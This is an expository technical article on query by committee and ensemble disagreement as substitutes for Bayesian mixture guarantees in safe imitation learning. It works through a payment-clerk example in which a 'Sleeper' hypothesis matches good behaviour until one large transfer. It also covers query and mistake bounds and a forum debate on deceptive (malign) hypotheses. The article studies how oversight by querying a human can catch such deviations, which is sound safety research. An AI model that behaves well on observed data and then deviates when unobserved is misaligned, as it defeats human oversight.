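# Ensemble Disagreement and Query by Committee as Practical Substitutes for Bayesian Mixture Guarantees

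## What does a mixture guarantee promise, and what must a practical substitute copy?

In query by committee, several machine learning models predict the answer for the same input, and the system asks a person for the correct answer when the predictions differ. The technique was originally developed to reduce labelling. Ensemble disagreement, meaning any measure of how far the models' outputs differ, also serves as a warning that the training data did not determine how to handle an input.

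A Bayesian learner keeps every explanation of its data and weights each one by its probability given that data. Theorems limit the harm a bad explanation can do in such a learner, but nobody can run one at scale. Committees of ordinary neural networks are practical to run, so AI safety researchers ask how much of the protection carries over to them.

### Three models of a clerk

Suppose a program is learning to imitate a clerk who releases or holds payments. It considers three hypotheses, each a complete rule for predicting the clerk's choice on any payment. Careful, the true hypothesis, predicts that the clerk will release routine payments and hold suspicious ones. Coin gives "release" and "hold" equal chances on every payment. Sleeper makes the same predictions as Careful except on one payment that has not arrived yet, a large transfer to an unknown account, where Careful predicts "hold"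 and Sleeper predicts "release". Sleeper is called a deceptive hypothesis because it fits the desired behaviour on all data so far but deviates on some later input, though the term does not imply intent.

Each hypothesis starts with a prior weight, say 0.2 for Careful, 0.5 for Coin and 0.3 for Sleeper. Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the clerk did, then rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the posterior. After seven decisions, Careful has a weight of 0.397, Sleeper 0.595 and Coin 0.008. Seven thousand more decisions would leave Careful and Sleeper at the same ratio of two to three, because they make identical predictions throughout.

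A Bayesian mixture predicts with the posterior-weighted average of its hypotheses. Its classical guarantee concerns regret, the amount by which a learner's total loss exceeds that of some comparison, here the best single hypothesis. The usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the learner gave to what happened. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) includes the short proof. The mixture's probability for a whole sequence is a sum with one term per hypothesis, so it is at least as large as any one of those terms:

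mixture(data) = Σ w(h) · h(data) ≥ w(best) · best(data)

Taking −log of both sides shows that the mixture's total loss exceeds that of the best hypothesis by at most log(1/w(best)). For N hypotheses of equal weight this is log N, the form given in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023). Hutter proved in *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction* that, when the true distribution is among the hypotheses, the mixture's predictions converge to the true ones and its total loss stays within a bound set by the loss of a predictor that used the true distribution from the start. Bad hypotheses affect these bounds only by taking prior weight from the best one, as a thousand Sleepers would from Careful.

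For the clerk, the regret is at most log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. When the large transfer arrives, the mixture gives "release" a probability of 0.60, so a program that acts by sampling from its own predictions will probably send the money. After the clerk's correct answer is counted, the mixture's total loss is 2.31 bits, which is within the bound even if the program has already sent the money.

Sleepers are a realistic concern in a broad enough hypothesis class. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) studied a mixture over all computable hypotheses that gives shorter programs more prior weight. A few extra lines of code can make any hypothesis switch to some other policy after an event that has never happened before, and they reduce its prior weight by a fixed factor. Until the event occurs, the altered program makes the same predictions as the original,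 so data can't change the ratio of their weights, and a fixed share of the mixture always predicts the switch. They proved that a reward-seeking agent can exploit this share while staying statistically close to the mixture, however safe the demonstrator was. As a remedy, they propose a learner that asks for help.

### A learner that asks

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) designed that learner in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. At each step it ranks the hypotheses by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it, where α is a small number the designer picks. It then gives each action the lowest probability that any kept hypothesis assigns to it. When the kept hypotheses assign different probabilities, these minimums add up to less than one. With the remaining probability, the learner queries the demonstrator,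 who picks the action. The learner treats only the demonstrator's choices as data.

With α set to 0.01 for the clerk, the learner at first keeps all three hypotheses. On a suspicious payment, Careful and Sleeper give "hold" a probability of 1 and Coin gives it 0.5, so the learner holds half the time and queries half the time. After seven answers, Coin's share has dropped below 1 percent, so the learner discards it and stops querying. When the large transfer arrives, Careful gives "release" zero probability and Sleeper gives "hold" zero probability. Both minimums are therefore zero, and the learner queries with certainty. The clerk holds the payment, and Sleeper's weight falls to zero.

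While the true hypothesis is in the kept set, the lowest probability that any hypothesis in the set gives an action cannot exceed the true probability, so the learner never takes an action unaided with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. If θ is the probability of a query, the total probability of any action, queries included, is at most (1 + θ) times the demonstrator's. The safety argument therefore depends on the true hypothesis staying in the kept set and on θ shrinking.

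Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that a true hypothesis with prior weight w stays in the kept set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 95 percent for the clerk. (In this example it cannot drop out at all, since a rule that is always right never loses weight.) They also proved that the expected sum of θ³ over an endless future is at most |A| α⁻³ (24/w + 12), where |A| is the number of available actions, so queries may continue but must become rare. Their main theorem bounds harm by limiting the chance that an event happens under the learner while the truth remains in the kept set, if the event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time. This limit falls towards zero as the event's probability under the demonstrator does. The proof requires no practice runs, resets or upper limit on how bad the event can be.

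The assumptions are stronger than the clerk example suggests. The most important is realizability, which means the hypothesis set must contain the demonstrator's true policy. The designer must choose α well below w without knowing w, and the paper has no general guidance on how to do this. The harm theorem also requires that the environment and the demonstrator respond to an action the same way regardless of who chose it.

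The constants are also very large. In the paper's toy problem, an assistant chooses restaurants for a travel agency's three fussy clients, and there are 531,441 possible models of the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner made about 487 queries per run and no client quit. With equal prior weights, the formula allows a sum of about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for the same problem. The harm bound is also very loose. With two actions, α at 0.01, a prior weight of 0.2 and 1,000 steps, it drops below 1 only for events that the demonstrator would cause with a probability under roughly 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰⁰. So the theorems are best read as showing that the protection exists and where it comes from. The next section covers how many queries a finite committee needs.

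Without realizability, the guarantee is less clear. The log(1/w) bound still holds, because its proof doesn't assume that the truth is in the class, but it now compares the mixture with the best hypothesis available, which may be poor. For some very large classes, even this comparison fails. *Universality of Bayesian mixture predictors* (2016) reports a class on which every Bayesian mixture has regret that grows linearly with time, while another predictor's regret grows more slowly. Such a class must be too large to give every member positive weight, since otherwise the short proof above would apply.

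Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, extended the approach from imitation to a guardrail that blocks risky actions. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data. One member is right, but nobody knows which. If the committee votes and the right member is in the minority, the committee can approve a harmful action. If it instead adopts the highest estimate of harm from any plausible member, it cannot underestimate the true risk.

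Their test shows that this caution can reduce reward. An agent chose among ten slot-machine arms, any of which exploded if it paid out too much, and the guardrail computed the exact posterior over 1,024 possible reward rules. With α near zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. With α near one, the agent died often. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that averaged the theories. This is a weak result for the cautious rule, but none of the 1,024 candidates was a Sleeper, so averaging was less risky here than it would be in the clerk's office.

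### Committees and their disagreement

All of this assumes an exact posterior. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues call the help-seeking imitator intractable and say they lack the tools to test it. The practical alternative is a committee, a finite set of models whose outputs the system compares on the same input. Argamon-Engelson and Dagan (2011), in *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers*, drew the members at random from an approximate posterior and requested a label when the members disagreed. In part-of-speech tagging, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, a committee of just two models greatly reduced the annotation needed.

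Sampling from a posterior over neural networks is hard, so the members usually come from repeated training runs. *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis* (2025) lists varying the starting weights, training settings and subsets of data as ways to produce them. A deep ensemble varies the starting weights. In *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) trained several networks, five by default, on the same full dataset from different random starting weights. They shuffled the order of the examples and averaged the networks' predictions equally. Results were worse when they gave each network its own random resample of the data, which holds only about 63 percent of the distinct examples.

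*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes this average as an implicit approximation to a Bayesian mixture. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues themselves drew a contrast. A Bayesian mixture assumes that one hypothesis is true and gradually selects it, whereas an ensemble combines its members and may do better when none of them is true. For a safety guarantee the contrast matters a good deal. Every bound above contains w, the prior weight of the truth, and a set of five trained networks supplies no such number. (Whether a single network trained by gradient descent can itself count as a mixture is a separate dispute, which a later section takes up.)

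There are two common measures of disagreement. Vote disagreement looks only at each member's top choice. With k members, C possible classes and V(c) votes for class c, Argamon-Engelson and Dagan define it as

D = −[1 / log min(k, C)] · Σ (V(c)/k) · log(V(c)/k)

This is 0 when all members agree and 1 when the votes split as evenly as they can. Mutual information uses the members' full probabilities. If H(p) = −Σ p log p is the entropy, or spread, of a prediction, then for members with equal weight

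I = H(average of the members' predictions) − average of H(each member's prediction)

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, derived a disagreement score from the information that a label is expected to give about which model is right. The score is the entropy of the committee's average prediction minus the average entropy of its members' predictions. It is large when the members are individually confident but contradict one another, and zero when they all make the same prediction, however uncertain. The score therefore excludes uncertainty that comes from real randomness and measures only epistemic uncertainty, which more data could remove.

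The two measures can rank inputs differently. In an example from Argamon-Engelson and Dagan, four models estimate the chance of heads for coins of three colours. The last column applies the mutual information formula to the same models.

| Coin | Estimated chance of heads | Vote disagreement | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.55, 0.55, 0.60, 0.60 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Blue | 0.45, 0.45, 0.55, 0.55 | 1.00 | 0.007 |
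| Green | 0.48, 0.75, 0.85, 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.12 |

Each model's prediction for a red coin is very uncertain, yet all four predict heads, so another label would probably not change that prediction. The models' votes split evenly on blue even though their estimates barely differ, and blue has much lower mutual information than green. For the clerk's large transfer, the choice of measure makes no difference, because a committee of Careful and Sleeper gives it the maximum score on both.

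### What a substitute has to copy

The Bayesian learner caught Sleeper because four conditions held at once. A committee has to meet all four, and later sections test whether it does.

1. A good member is present. This is the committee's version of realizability. If five members were fair draws from the clerk posterior, the chance of missing Careful would be about 8 percent. If Careful held only 1 percent of the posterior, the chance would be 95 percent. Training runs are not fair draws from a posterior, so the real odds are unknown.

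2. The good member keeps its weight in the decision. In the Bayesian case, as Bengio and colleagues show, the posterior weight of the truth stays above δ times its prior weight forever, with probability at least 1 − δ, and taking the minimum gives it a veto. Plain averaging removes the veto. An ensemble of one Careful and four Sleepers releases the transfer with probability 0.8, even though the disagreement is there to measure.

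3. The disagreement shows before the learner acts. Careful and Sleeper agree on all past payments, so no test on past data can separate them. They have to differ visibly on the transfer itself, while there is still time to stop it. If every member is wrong about the transfer in the same way, which is called co-failure, disagreement is zero and no query goes out.

4. A query is safe, and someone answers it. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, give the simplest case for needing one. Of two untried actions, one leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and a learner on its own cannot tell which is which. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) likewise argues that trial and error works only where catastrophe is impossible, and calls for a designated supervisor. The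 definition of regret has to reflect this too. Plaut and colleagues compare the agent with its mentor from the same starting point, each on its own path. Some weaker definitions judge the agent only on the path it actually took, so that an agent already stuck with low reward counts as a success. Nor is waiting for an answer always harmless. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum post that presented the imitation theorem, one commenter asked what would happen if many well-behaved systems all stopped to wait at the same moment.

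## How many mistakes and queries does a finite committee need?

Mistakes and queries are easiest to count when the committee consists of N fixed rules, each giving one of two possible answers, and one unknown rule is never wrong. Assume the inputs arrive in the worst possible order. A system can act on its best guess and accept some mistakes, or it can query whenever the members disagree. Both policies have exact limits, which differ greatly when the committee is large.

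### One member is always right

The members that have matched every label so far form the version space. The halving algorithm predicts whatever most of the version space predicts, then receives the correct label and drops every member that got it wrong. Each mistake therefore removes at least half of the version space. The perfect member always survives, so the algorithm makes at most log₂ N mistakes on a committee of N members. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* (2019) gives this bound for halving. The algorithm needs the correct label after every prediction because it can't detect its mistakes otherwise.

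The unanimity rule acts only when the whole version space agrees, and queries otherwise. *Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) calls this the enumeration algorithm. When two members disagree, at least one of them is wrong, so every query removes at least one member, and after N − 1 queries only the perfect one is left. The rule never makes a mistake, since the perfect member is part of every unanimous vote.

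With 16 members, halving makes at most 4 mistakes and unanimity needs at most 15 queries, but different input sequences produce these two worst cases. For example, if the members are numbered 0 to 15 in four-digit binary, and each predicts "hold" on the nth payment when its nth digit is 1, the version space splits eight to eight, four to four, two to two, and one to one over four payments. Halving makes four mistakes if its guess is wrong every time, and the unanimity rule needs only four queries on the same payments.

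Suppose that exactly one of 16 accounts is fraudulent, and that each member would hold payments to a different account and release all others. The first payment splits the committee 15 to 1. The unanimity rule queries on each new account until it reaches the fraudulent one, which can take 15 queries. Halving keeps releasing payments and makes at most one mistake, on the fraudulent account. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, use a class of this form to show how hard it is to learn without mistakes. Their general condition for the bound of N − 1 queries to be exact is that every group of two or more members has some input on which one member disagrees with all the others.

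Li and colleagues built a general framework around the safe policy. A "knows what it knows" learner must either answer accurately or say "I don't know". It sees the correct answer only after saying "I don't know", which counts as a query, and the number of queries must have a limit that holds for any order of inputs. For some problems this limit is very large. Suppose the rule to be learned has the form "these particular features must all be present", chosen from n features. A learner that guesses makes at most n + 1 mistakes, while one that may not guess can need on the order of 2^(n/2) queries. For n = 40, that is at most 41 mistakes compared with roughly a million queries.

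Two of their extensions bring the setting closer to real committees. The first allows members that are still learning, each with its own limit on don't-knows. The committee queries whenever a member is unsure or two members conflict, and the total is at most the sum of the members' limits plus N − 1. The second allows random outcomes, which require more queries. By their formula, estimating the bias of one coin to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence takes 738 observations. For K probabilistic models, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence Predictors* (2013) gives a learner whose don't-knows grow in proportion to (K/ε²) ln(K/δ), where ε is the permitted error in its predicted probabilities and δ is the permitted chance of failure. The number of queries therefore grows a little faster than the committee.

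### Trading mistakes for queries

Sayedi and colleagues asked how many don't-knows a learner can avoid if it may make k mistakes. With k = 1 and a committee of N, their learner follows the majority when the minority has fewer than √N members, and says "don't know" otherwise. Before the first mistake, each don't-know removes at least √N members, so there are at most √N of them. A mistake leaves only the minority, which has fewer than √N members. The learner then answers only when all remaining members agree, which adds at most √N don't-knows. The total is at most 2√N, which a slightly better threshold reduces to about √(2N). For general k, the limit is (k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1)).

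They point out that this is an old puzzle about dropping eggs from a building. The aim is to find the highest of N floors from which an egg survives the fall. A person with one egg has to go up one floor at a time from the bottom. A person with two eggs can skip floors, because if the first egg breaks, the person can finish the search with the second. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake.

Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, found the optimal deterministic strategy and a tighter formula. Mistakes and don't-knows together number at most the largest t for which

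C(t, 0) + C(t, 1) + … + C(t, k + 1) ≤ N

where C(t, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from t. Some classes reach this limit exactly, including rules that compare one number with a threshold.

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on mistakes plus don't-knows, 16 members | Same limit, 1,000,000 members |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 5 | 1,413 |
| 2 | 4 | 181 |
| 3 | 4 | 70 |
| 4 | 4 | 42 |

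Almost all of the reduction in queries comes from allowing the first mistake. That trade suits a spam filter very well but not the clerk's office, where the one mistake could be the large transfer. *Online Learning with Abstention* (2017) makes the same point in terms of penalties. If the learner sees every label, "knows what it knows" is the special case in which a mistake carries an infinite penalty and an abstention a finite one.

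The figures for one or more mistakes also depend on Sayedi and colleagues' learner seeing the correct label after every round, including rounds on which it gave a confident answer. A deployed system often gets a label only if it requests one. Helmbold and Panizza (1997) studied that case in *Some Label Efficient Learning Results*, again with one perfect committee member. They count no mistake on a round where the learner requests the label, reasoning that it can wait for the label before acting.

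Their adversary shows the learner a case where one member disagrees with all the others, and repeats that split until the learner makes a query. If the learner is certain to query eventually, the adversary makes the majority right, so the query removes only one member. If there is any chance that the learner never queries, the adversary makes the dissenter right, and the expected number of mistakes grows without limit. A learner with a bounded expected number of mistakes must therefore be prepared to make close to N − 1 queries.

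A learner that requests fewer labels can be forced to make more mistakes. If a learner follows the majority and requests at most L labels in expectation, with L no more than N/3, then an adversary can force at least 2T/(9L) expected mistakes over T rounds. For 16 members, five labels and 900 payments, this lower bound is 40 mistakes. A simple learner that requests labels at random whenever the members differ makes at most (T − L)(log₂ N)/L mistakes, so the lower bound is tight up to a factor of order log N.

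Helmbold and Panizza then improved on the simple learner by varying the chance of a request with the split. If a fraction r of the version space is in the minority and the learner can tolerate M expected mistakes, it requests the label with probability

p(r) = log N / (log N + M · log(1/r))

With 16 members and M = 1, the learner queries with probability 0.8 on an even split and 0.5 when one member disagrees with the other fifteen. With M = 4, these probabilities fall to 0.5 and 0.2. Querying more often on even splits makes sense for saving labels, since those splits yield the most information. But it is worrying for safety, because the learner queries least often when there is one dissenter, and a committee with a single good member would split that way on the large transfer.

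### Bad members that take turns

In the 2021 discussion of the forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described a case with the same structure as Helmbold and Panizza's but far higher stakes. There are N hypotheses about a human, one of them correct, and N decisions, any of which could be catastrophic. On one decision, all N − 1 bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the other N − 1 decisions, a different bad hypothesis wrongly predicts that the correct action would be catastrophic, while the other bad hypotheses predict correctly.

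Every decision therefore looks the same to the learner, with one hypothesis disagreeing with all the others. The dissenter is wrong on all but one decision, where it is the only hypothesis that would prevent a catastrophe. The earlier answers don't show which decision that is. The fraudulent account is a small example of this case. With 16 hypotheses, a learner that queries eight decisions chosen at random and follows the majority on the other eight has a 50 percent chance of catastrophe.

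A learner that always queries stays safe and may finish early, because the first query on the decisive decision eliminates every remaining bad hypothesis. If the decisive decision is equally likely to fall anywhere in the order, the expected number of queries for N = 16 is 8.4, and the worst case is 15. Both grow in proportion to N, so averaging does not change the conclusion.

If the prior weights are equal, N is one divided by the prior weight of the truth. Christiano concluded that the number of queries must grow with N, whereas learning theorists usually hope it will grow only with the logarithm of N. He guessed that the correct model of a human has a prior weight below 2 to the power of −10¹⁴, and no one could answer 2 to the power of 10¹⁴ queries.

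Michael Cohen, first author on the imitation theorem paper, agreed that the dependence could be no better than this and added that the proved bound was worse. But he doubted that real hypotheses would behave so awkwardly from the start. If the first observation is any paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the hypotheses with more prior weight than the truth would probably have predicted something else, so early observations should remove wrong hypotheses in large groups, as in halving. Cohen was less sure that this phase would last. Once it ends, the surviving wrong hypotheses are ones that can predict correctly but deviate at selected moments, and the relevant quantity becomes the weight of the truth relative to theirs. That ratio is far less extreme than the truth's original prior weight, though nobody in the discussion could estimate it reliably.

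These counts all apply even to the worst possible inputs. When inputs arrive at random, querying on disagreement can save many more labels, under conditions described in the next section.

### Kosoy's algorithm

In the same discussion, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of AI alignment, sketched an algorithm that needs fewer queries if the deceptive hypotheses, which Kosoy calls malign, have a total prior weight of at most ε. Kosoy also assumes that the true hypothesis has a prior weight of at least δ, so the learner starts by discarding every hypothesis with a weight below δ. All hypotheses are deterministic, and there are two actions, 0 and 1.

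On each round, let p₀ be the total prior weight of the surviving hypotheses that predict 0, and p₁ the total for those that predict 1.

1. If p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or if p₁ is zero, output 0.
2. If p₁ is greater than p₀ + ε, or if p₀ is zero, output 1.
3. Otherwise, query the human and remove every hypothesis that predicted wrongly.

The deceptive hypotheses cannot create a lead of more than ε, so the same side would win without them. If, as Kosoy assumes, a predictor built only from the other hypotheses is safe, then the output is safe too.

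The number of queries is O(log(1/ε) + ε/δ). While the surviving weight is much larger than ε, a query happens only when the two sides are nearly equal, so each answer removes about half of the weight. This takes roughly log(1/ε) queries. Once the surviving weight is on the order of ε, each query may remove only one hypothesis, but each hypothesis weighs at least δ, so at most about ε/δ hypotheses are left to remove.

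A committee of 16 equally weighted members, at most two of them deceptive, has δ = 1/16 and ε = 2/16. The learner now ignores a lone dissenter among 16 and queries only when the sides differ by two members or fewer. Working through the possible splits shows that it needs at most five queries, while the unanimity rule could need 15. The difference grows with the size of the committee. With δ = 0.0001 there may be 10,000 hypotheses, and the unanimity rule could need 9,999 queries. If ε = 0.01, a careful version of the argument above limits Kosoy's learner to 113 queries.

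The algorithm saves nothing in Christiano's hard case, where N − 1 of the N hypotheses are bad and ε/δ is therefore N − 1. It helps only if the deceptive hypotheses are a small part of the prior. It also no longer guarantees that the learner is never wrong. When harmless but mistaken hypotheses outweigh the truth by more than ε, the learner makes their mistake without asking.

The usefulness of the bound then depends on the ratio ε/δ. Christiano thought there was a significant probability that the ratio is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) or more, which would make the bound useless. One reason for concern is that a short program can be padded with code that does nothing. If a deceptive program is 100 bits shorter than the true one, around 2¹⁰⁰ padded copies of it are still no longer than the true one. Kosoy was more hopeful and suggested building the prior so that deceptive hypotheses lose their advantage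 in length, but neither had a way to measure the ratio.

Christiano's second objection was about computation. Searching for a neural network resembles searching for the single most probable hypothesis, and an efficient system will probably run one hypothesis most of the time. Running enough hypotheses to apply Kosoy's rule could multiply the computation needed for each decision by ε/δ. This objection applies directly to practical committees, which usually have five or ten members.

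The safety assumption may also fail, because each action in a sequence might come from a different harmless hypothesis and the sequence as a whole might still do damage. Kosoy noted that the premise that a query is always safe "can and should be questioned". For a human whose choices are partly random, Christiano expected on the order of ε²/δ² queries, or roughly 10,000 in the example with ε/δ = 100, without giving a proof.

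### When no member is always right

Real committees rarely contain a perfect member, which makes elimination dangerous. If a nearly careful member misjudges one routine invoice, both halving and the unanimity rule discard it permanently. Sleeper makes no mistakes before the large transfer, so it stays in. If only Sleepers are left by then, they all predict "release" and the unanimity rule sends the money without a query.

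Weighted majority replaces elimination with a penalty. Each member starts with a weight of 1 and loses half of its weight whenever it is wrong, and the system follows the heavier side. When the system errs, at least half of the total weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls by at least a quarter. After M mistakes the total is at most N(3/4)^M, while a member that has made m mistakes still weighs (1/2)^m. Combining the two gives

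M ≤ 2.41 · (m + log₂ N)

If the best of 16 members makes ten mistakes, the system makes at most 33. *Algorithms and Improved bounds for online learning under finite hypothesis class* uses halving until the version space is empty, then switches to weighted majority, counting each member's mistakes from the start.

Exponential weights bring the system closer to the best member's performance by choosing which member to follow at random, with probability proportional to e^(−η × mistakes so far), where η sets how quickly mistakes lower a member's probability. With N members and η tuned to the number of rounds T, the expected regret, or number of mistakes beyond the best member's, is at most √((T/2) ln N). For 16 members and 10,000 payments, that is at most 118. Running every member on every input may take a lot of computation. Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013), in *Advice-Efficient Prediction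 with Expert Advice*, showed that consulting only M of the N members on each round multiplies the regret bound by √(N/M), so consulting four of 16 doubles it.

Both methods receive the correct label on every round. *Minimizing Regret with Label Efficient Prediction* (Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, 2004) studies label-efficient prediction, in which the learner receives a label only when it requests one and has a fixed number of requests. A standard approach is to request labels at random and give each observed mistake extra weight to account for the unobserved ones. With m requests, the expected regret is at most T√(2 ln N / m). If the learner requests 1,000 labels for the 10,000 payments, this bound is about 745, up from 118 with every label. The paper gives matching upper and lower bounds for a fixed number of requests. It also proves that average regret can fall to zero when the number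 of requests grows only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of rounds.

In *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts*, Castro, Hellström and van Erven (2023) built a forecaster that collects labels selectively and keeps the optimal regret guarantee in the worst case. If one member is strictly better than the others on average, the number of labels the forecaster needs grows roughly as the square root of the number of rounds. This is good evidence that a committee can use disagreement to save labels even without a perfect member. The guarantee covers regret, and it does not ensure a query on any particular payment.

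Zhang and Chaudhuri showed that no choice of queries can fully remove this weakness. They proved that if the best member is wrong on at most l inputs, a learner guaranteed to make fewer than l mistakes may have to abstain any number of times. Their proof needs only a committee of one, whose member is wrong on l unknown inputs. Without a second member, no disagreement can reveal which inputs those are. Randomising between answers and abstentions does not help.

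If the learner may make k mistakes, with k at least l, its mistakes and abstentions together again have a finite limit of e(k + 1)·N^(1/(k+1−l)), where e is about 2.72. Suppose the best of 16 members errs once. The limit is about 87 if the learner may also err once, and about 33 if it may err twice. With a perfect member and no mistakes allowed, the limit was 15.

### Why low regret is a weak safety promise

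Regret counts every mistake equally, whether it loses a fortune or misfiles an invoice. A regret of 118 over 10,000 payments means an error rate only 1.2 percentage points above the best member's, but those extra mistakes could easily include the large transfer.

Giving serious errors a larger loss does not fix the bound, because the bound grows with the largest possible loss. If the loss for the transfer is a million times the loss for an invoice, the guarantee for exponential weights allows an expected excess loss equal to 118 lost transfers. *Reliable prediction* (jessicat, 2016) argues more generally that the usual bounds of statistical learning theory are too weak when one mistaken prediction can cause a catastrophe and new inputs may not resemble the training data. It proposes a predictor that is either reliable or able to indicate when it might not be, which is close to what Li and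 colleagues require.

Measuring regret against the best member causes a separate problem. Suppose that over 10,000 payments the nearly careful member makes 12 small errors and Sleeper makes only one, releasing the large transfer. Sleeper is the best member by error count, so a system that always copied it would have zero regret even though it sent the money. A larger committee lowers this risk only if it adds a member that would hold the transfer. If every member would release it, sending the money adds nothing to the regret. A later section reports how often language models fail together like this.

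## What does query by committee prove, and on what assumptions?

Query by committee is the best-known way to save labels by querying on disagreement when inputs arrive at random. Its main theorem bounds average error, and the proof requires committee members to be drawn at random from an exact posterior.

### Splitting the version space

Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992), in *Query by Committee*, proposed a committee with an even number of members, 2k. Their algorithm repeats four steps.

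1. Draw 2k rules at random from the version space, so that each rule's chance is proportional to its prior weight.
2. Find an input that k of the rules label positive and the other k label negative.
3. Query the correct label for that input.
4. Remove every rule that predicted the wrong label, then return to step 1.

An even split among the committee members suggests that the whole version space splits about evenly on that input, so the answer will remove about half of it and yield about one bit of information. A larger committee estimates the split more accurately, so the information per query approaches one bit.

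Helmbold and Panizza's learner queried less often when only one member dissented. With more than two members, the algorithm discussed here never queries in that case, so it is an even worse alarm. Most of the theory concerns two-member committees, where any disagreement is an even split. The learner takes inputs one at a time from a stream, draws two new rules for each input, and queries if their predictions differ.

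### Learning one limit

Suppose the clerk holds every payment above some limit and releases the rest. Amounts are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the prior on the limit is uniform. If the clerk has released a payment of 0.40 and held one of 0.70, the limit lies between them, so the version space is an interval of width w = 0.30.

Two rules from this interval disagree on a payment only if its amount falls between their limits. The average distance between two random points in an interval of width w is w/3, so the learner queries the next payment with probability w/3, which is 0.10 here.

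Each query divides the interval into fractions F and 1 − F. The answer yields on average H(F) = −F ln F − (1 − F) ln(1 − F) nats of information, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The two rules disagree with probability 2F(1 − F), which is highest in the middle of the interval, so F has density 6F(1 − F) among the payments that the learner queries. The average information per query is therefore

∫₀¹ 6F(1 − F) · H(F) dF = 7/12 nat ≈ 0.84 bits

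Freund, Seung and colleagues reported this value for the problem in *Information, prediction, and query by committee*. It doesn't depend on w, so the twentieth query gives as much information as the first. Seung and colleagues showed that a random payment gives only w/2 nats on average, because most payments fall outside the interval once it is narrow.

On average, each query leaves 60 percent of the interval. After 20 queries, a rule from the remaining interval is wrong on about one payment in 82,000. Labeling 20 random payments instead would leave an average error of 3 percent, and matching the committee would take about 55,000 random labels.

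The drawback, as Seung and colleagues noted, is a longer wait between queries. When the members disagree on one payment in 82,000, the learner has to look through about that many to find its next query. This matters little if unlabelled inputs are free. Seung and colleagues also simulated perceptrons, which classify an input by which side of a flat boundary it falls on. The committee did about as well as labelling randomly chosen inputs until the number of labels was comparable to the number of weights, and only then did better.

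### Why the error falls exponentially

In the threshold example, the chance that two committee members disagree equals the chance that one member is wrong. This holds because the clerk's true limit is itself a random draw from the prior, so after any set of answers, it has the same probability distribution as the limit of a newly drawn committee member.

Freund, Seung and colleagues (1997), in *Selective Sampling Using the Query by Committee Algorithm*, built a general theorem on this equality. It requires every query to yield more than g bits on average, whatever the earlier queries and answers were. It also requires a finite VC dimension d, a measure of how many different labellings the rules can produce, which is 1 for thresholds. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner then stops with an error below ε after at most

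n₀ = (10(d + 1)/g) · ln(4m₀/δ)

labels. Here m₀ is a limit on the number of inputs it examines, which grows roughly as 1/ε. The number of labels therefore grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε, and so the error falls exponentially in the number of labels.

The proof compares the information in all the labels with the information in the queried labels. The labels of m random inputs carry at most about d · log(m/d) bits, because a class of VC dimension d can label m inputs in only (m/d)^d ways, up to constants. The labels of n queries carry at least about g · n/2 bits. Since the queried labels are a subset of all the labels, n can grow only as fast as log m. The gaps between queries must therefore lengthen exponentially, so members rarely disagree and, by the equality above, are rarely wrong.

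The learner stops after a long enough run of inputs without a disagreement. This rule doesn't require the values of g or d. For an error of 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, a learner that has made six queries stops after 808 payments in a row without a disagreement.

As with the imitation theorem, the constants are loose. For the threshold example at the same error and confidence, the limits are 487 labels and 9.6 million payments, although seven queries bring the average error below 1 percent. The limits' growth rate is more informative. Reducing the error a hundredfold raises the limit on labels only to 609, but the limit on payments to 1.6 billion.

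Informative queries alone do not guarantee a low error. Suppose the clerk has one limit for domestic payments and another for foreign ones, and both kinds are equally common. A learner that always asks about the midpoint of the domestic interval gains a full bit each time, but it never learns the foreign limit, and its overall error stays above one in six. Query by committee avoids this because its queries come from the stream of real payments. Freund and colleagues mention another problem with invented queries. When Baum and Lang let an algorithm construct images of handwritten characters to ask about, many showed no recognisable character.

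Proving that g exists is the hard part. For one family of linear rules with uniform distributions, Freund and colleagues proved a lower bound of 0.672 bits in any number of dimensions. Their lower bound for perceptrons is much weaker, at 0.672 · α^(5d), where d is the number of dimensions and α is below 1 and measures how closely an initial batch of labels has determined the direction of the boundary. At α = 0.9 in ten dimensions, this is about 0.0035 bits, which makes the limit on labels roughly 200 times larger. They left noisy labels and classes without a perfect rule as open problems.

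### Relaxing the assumptions

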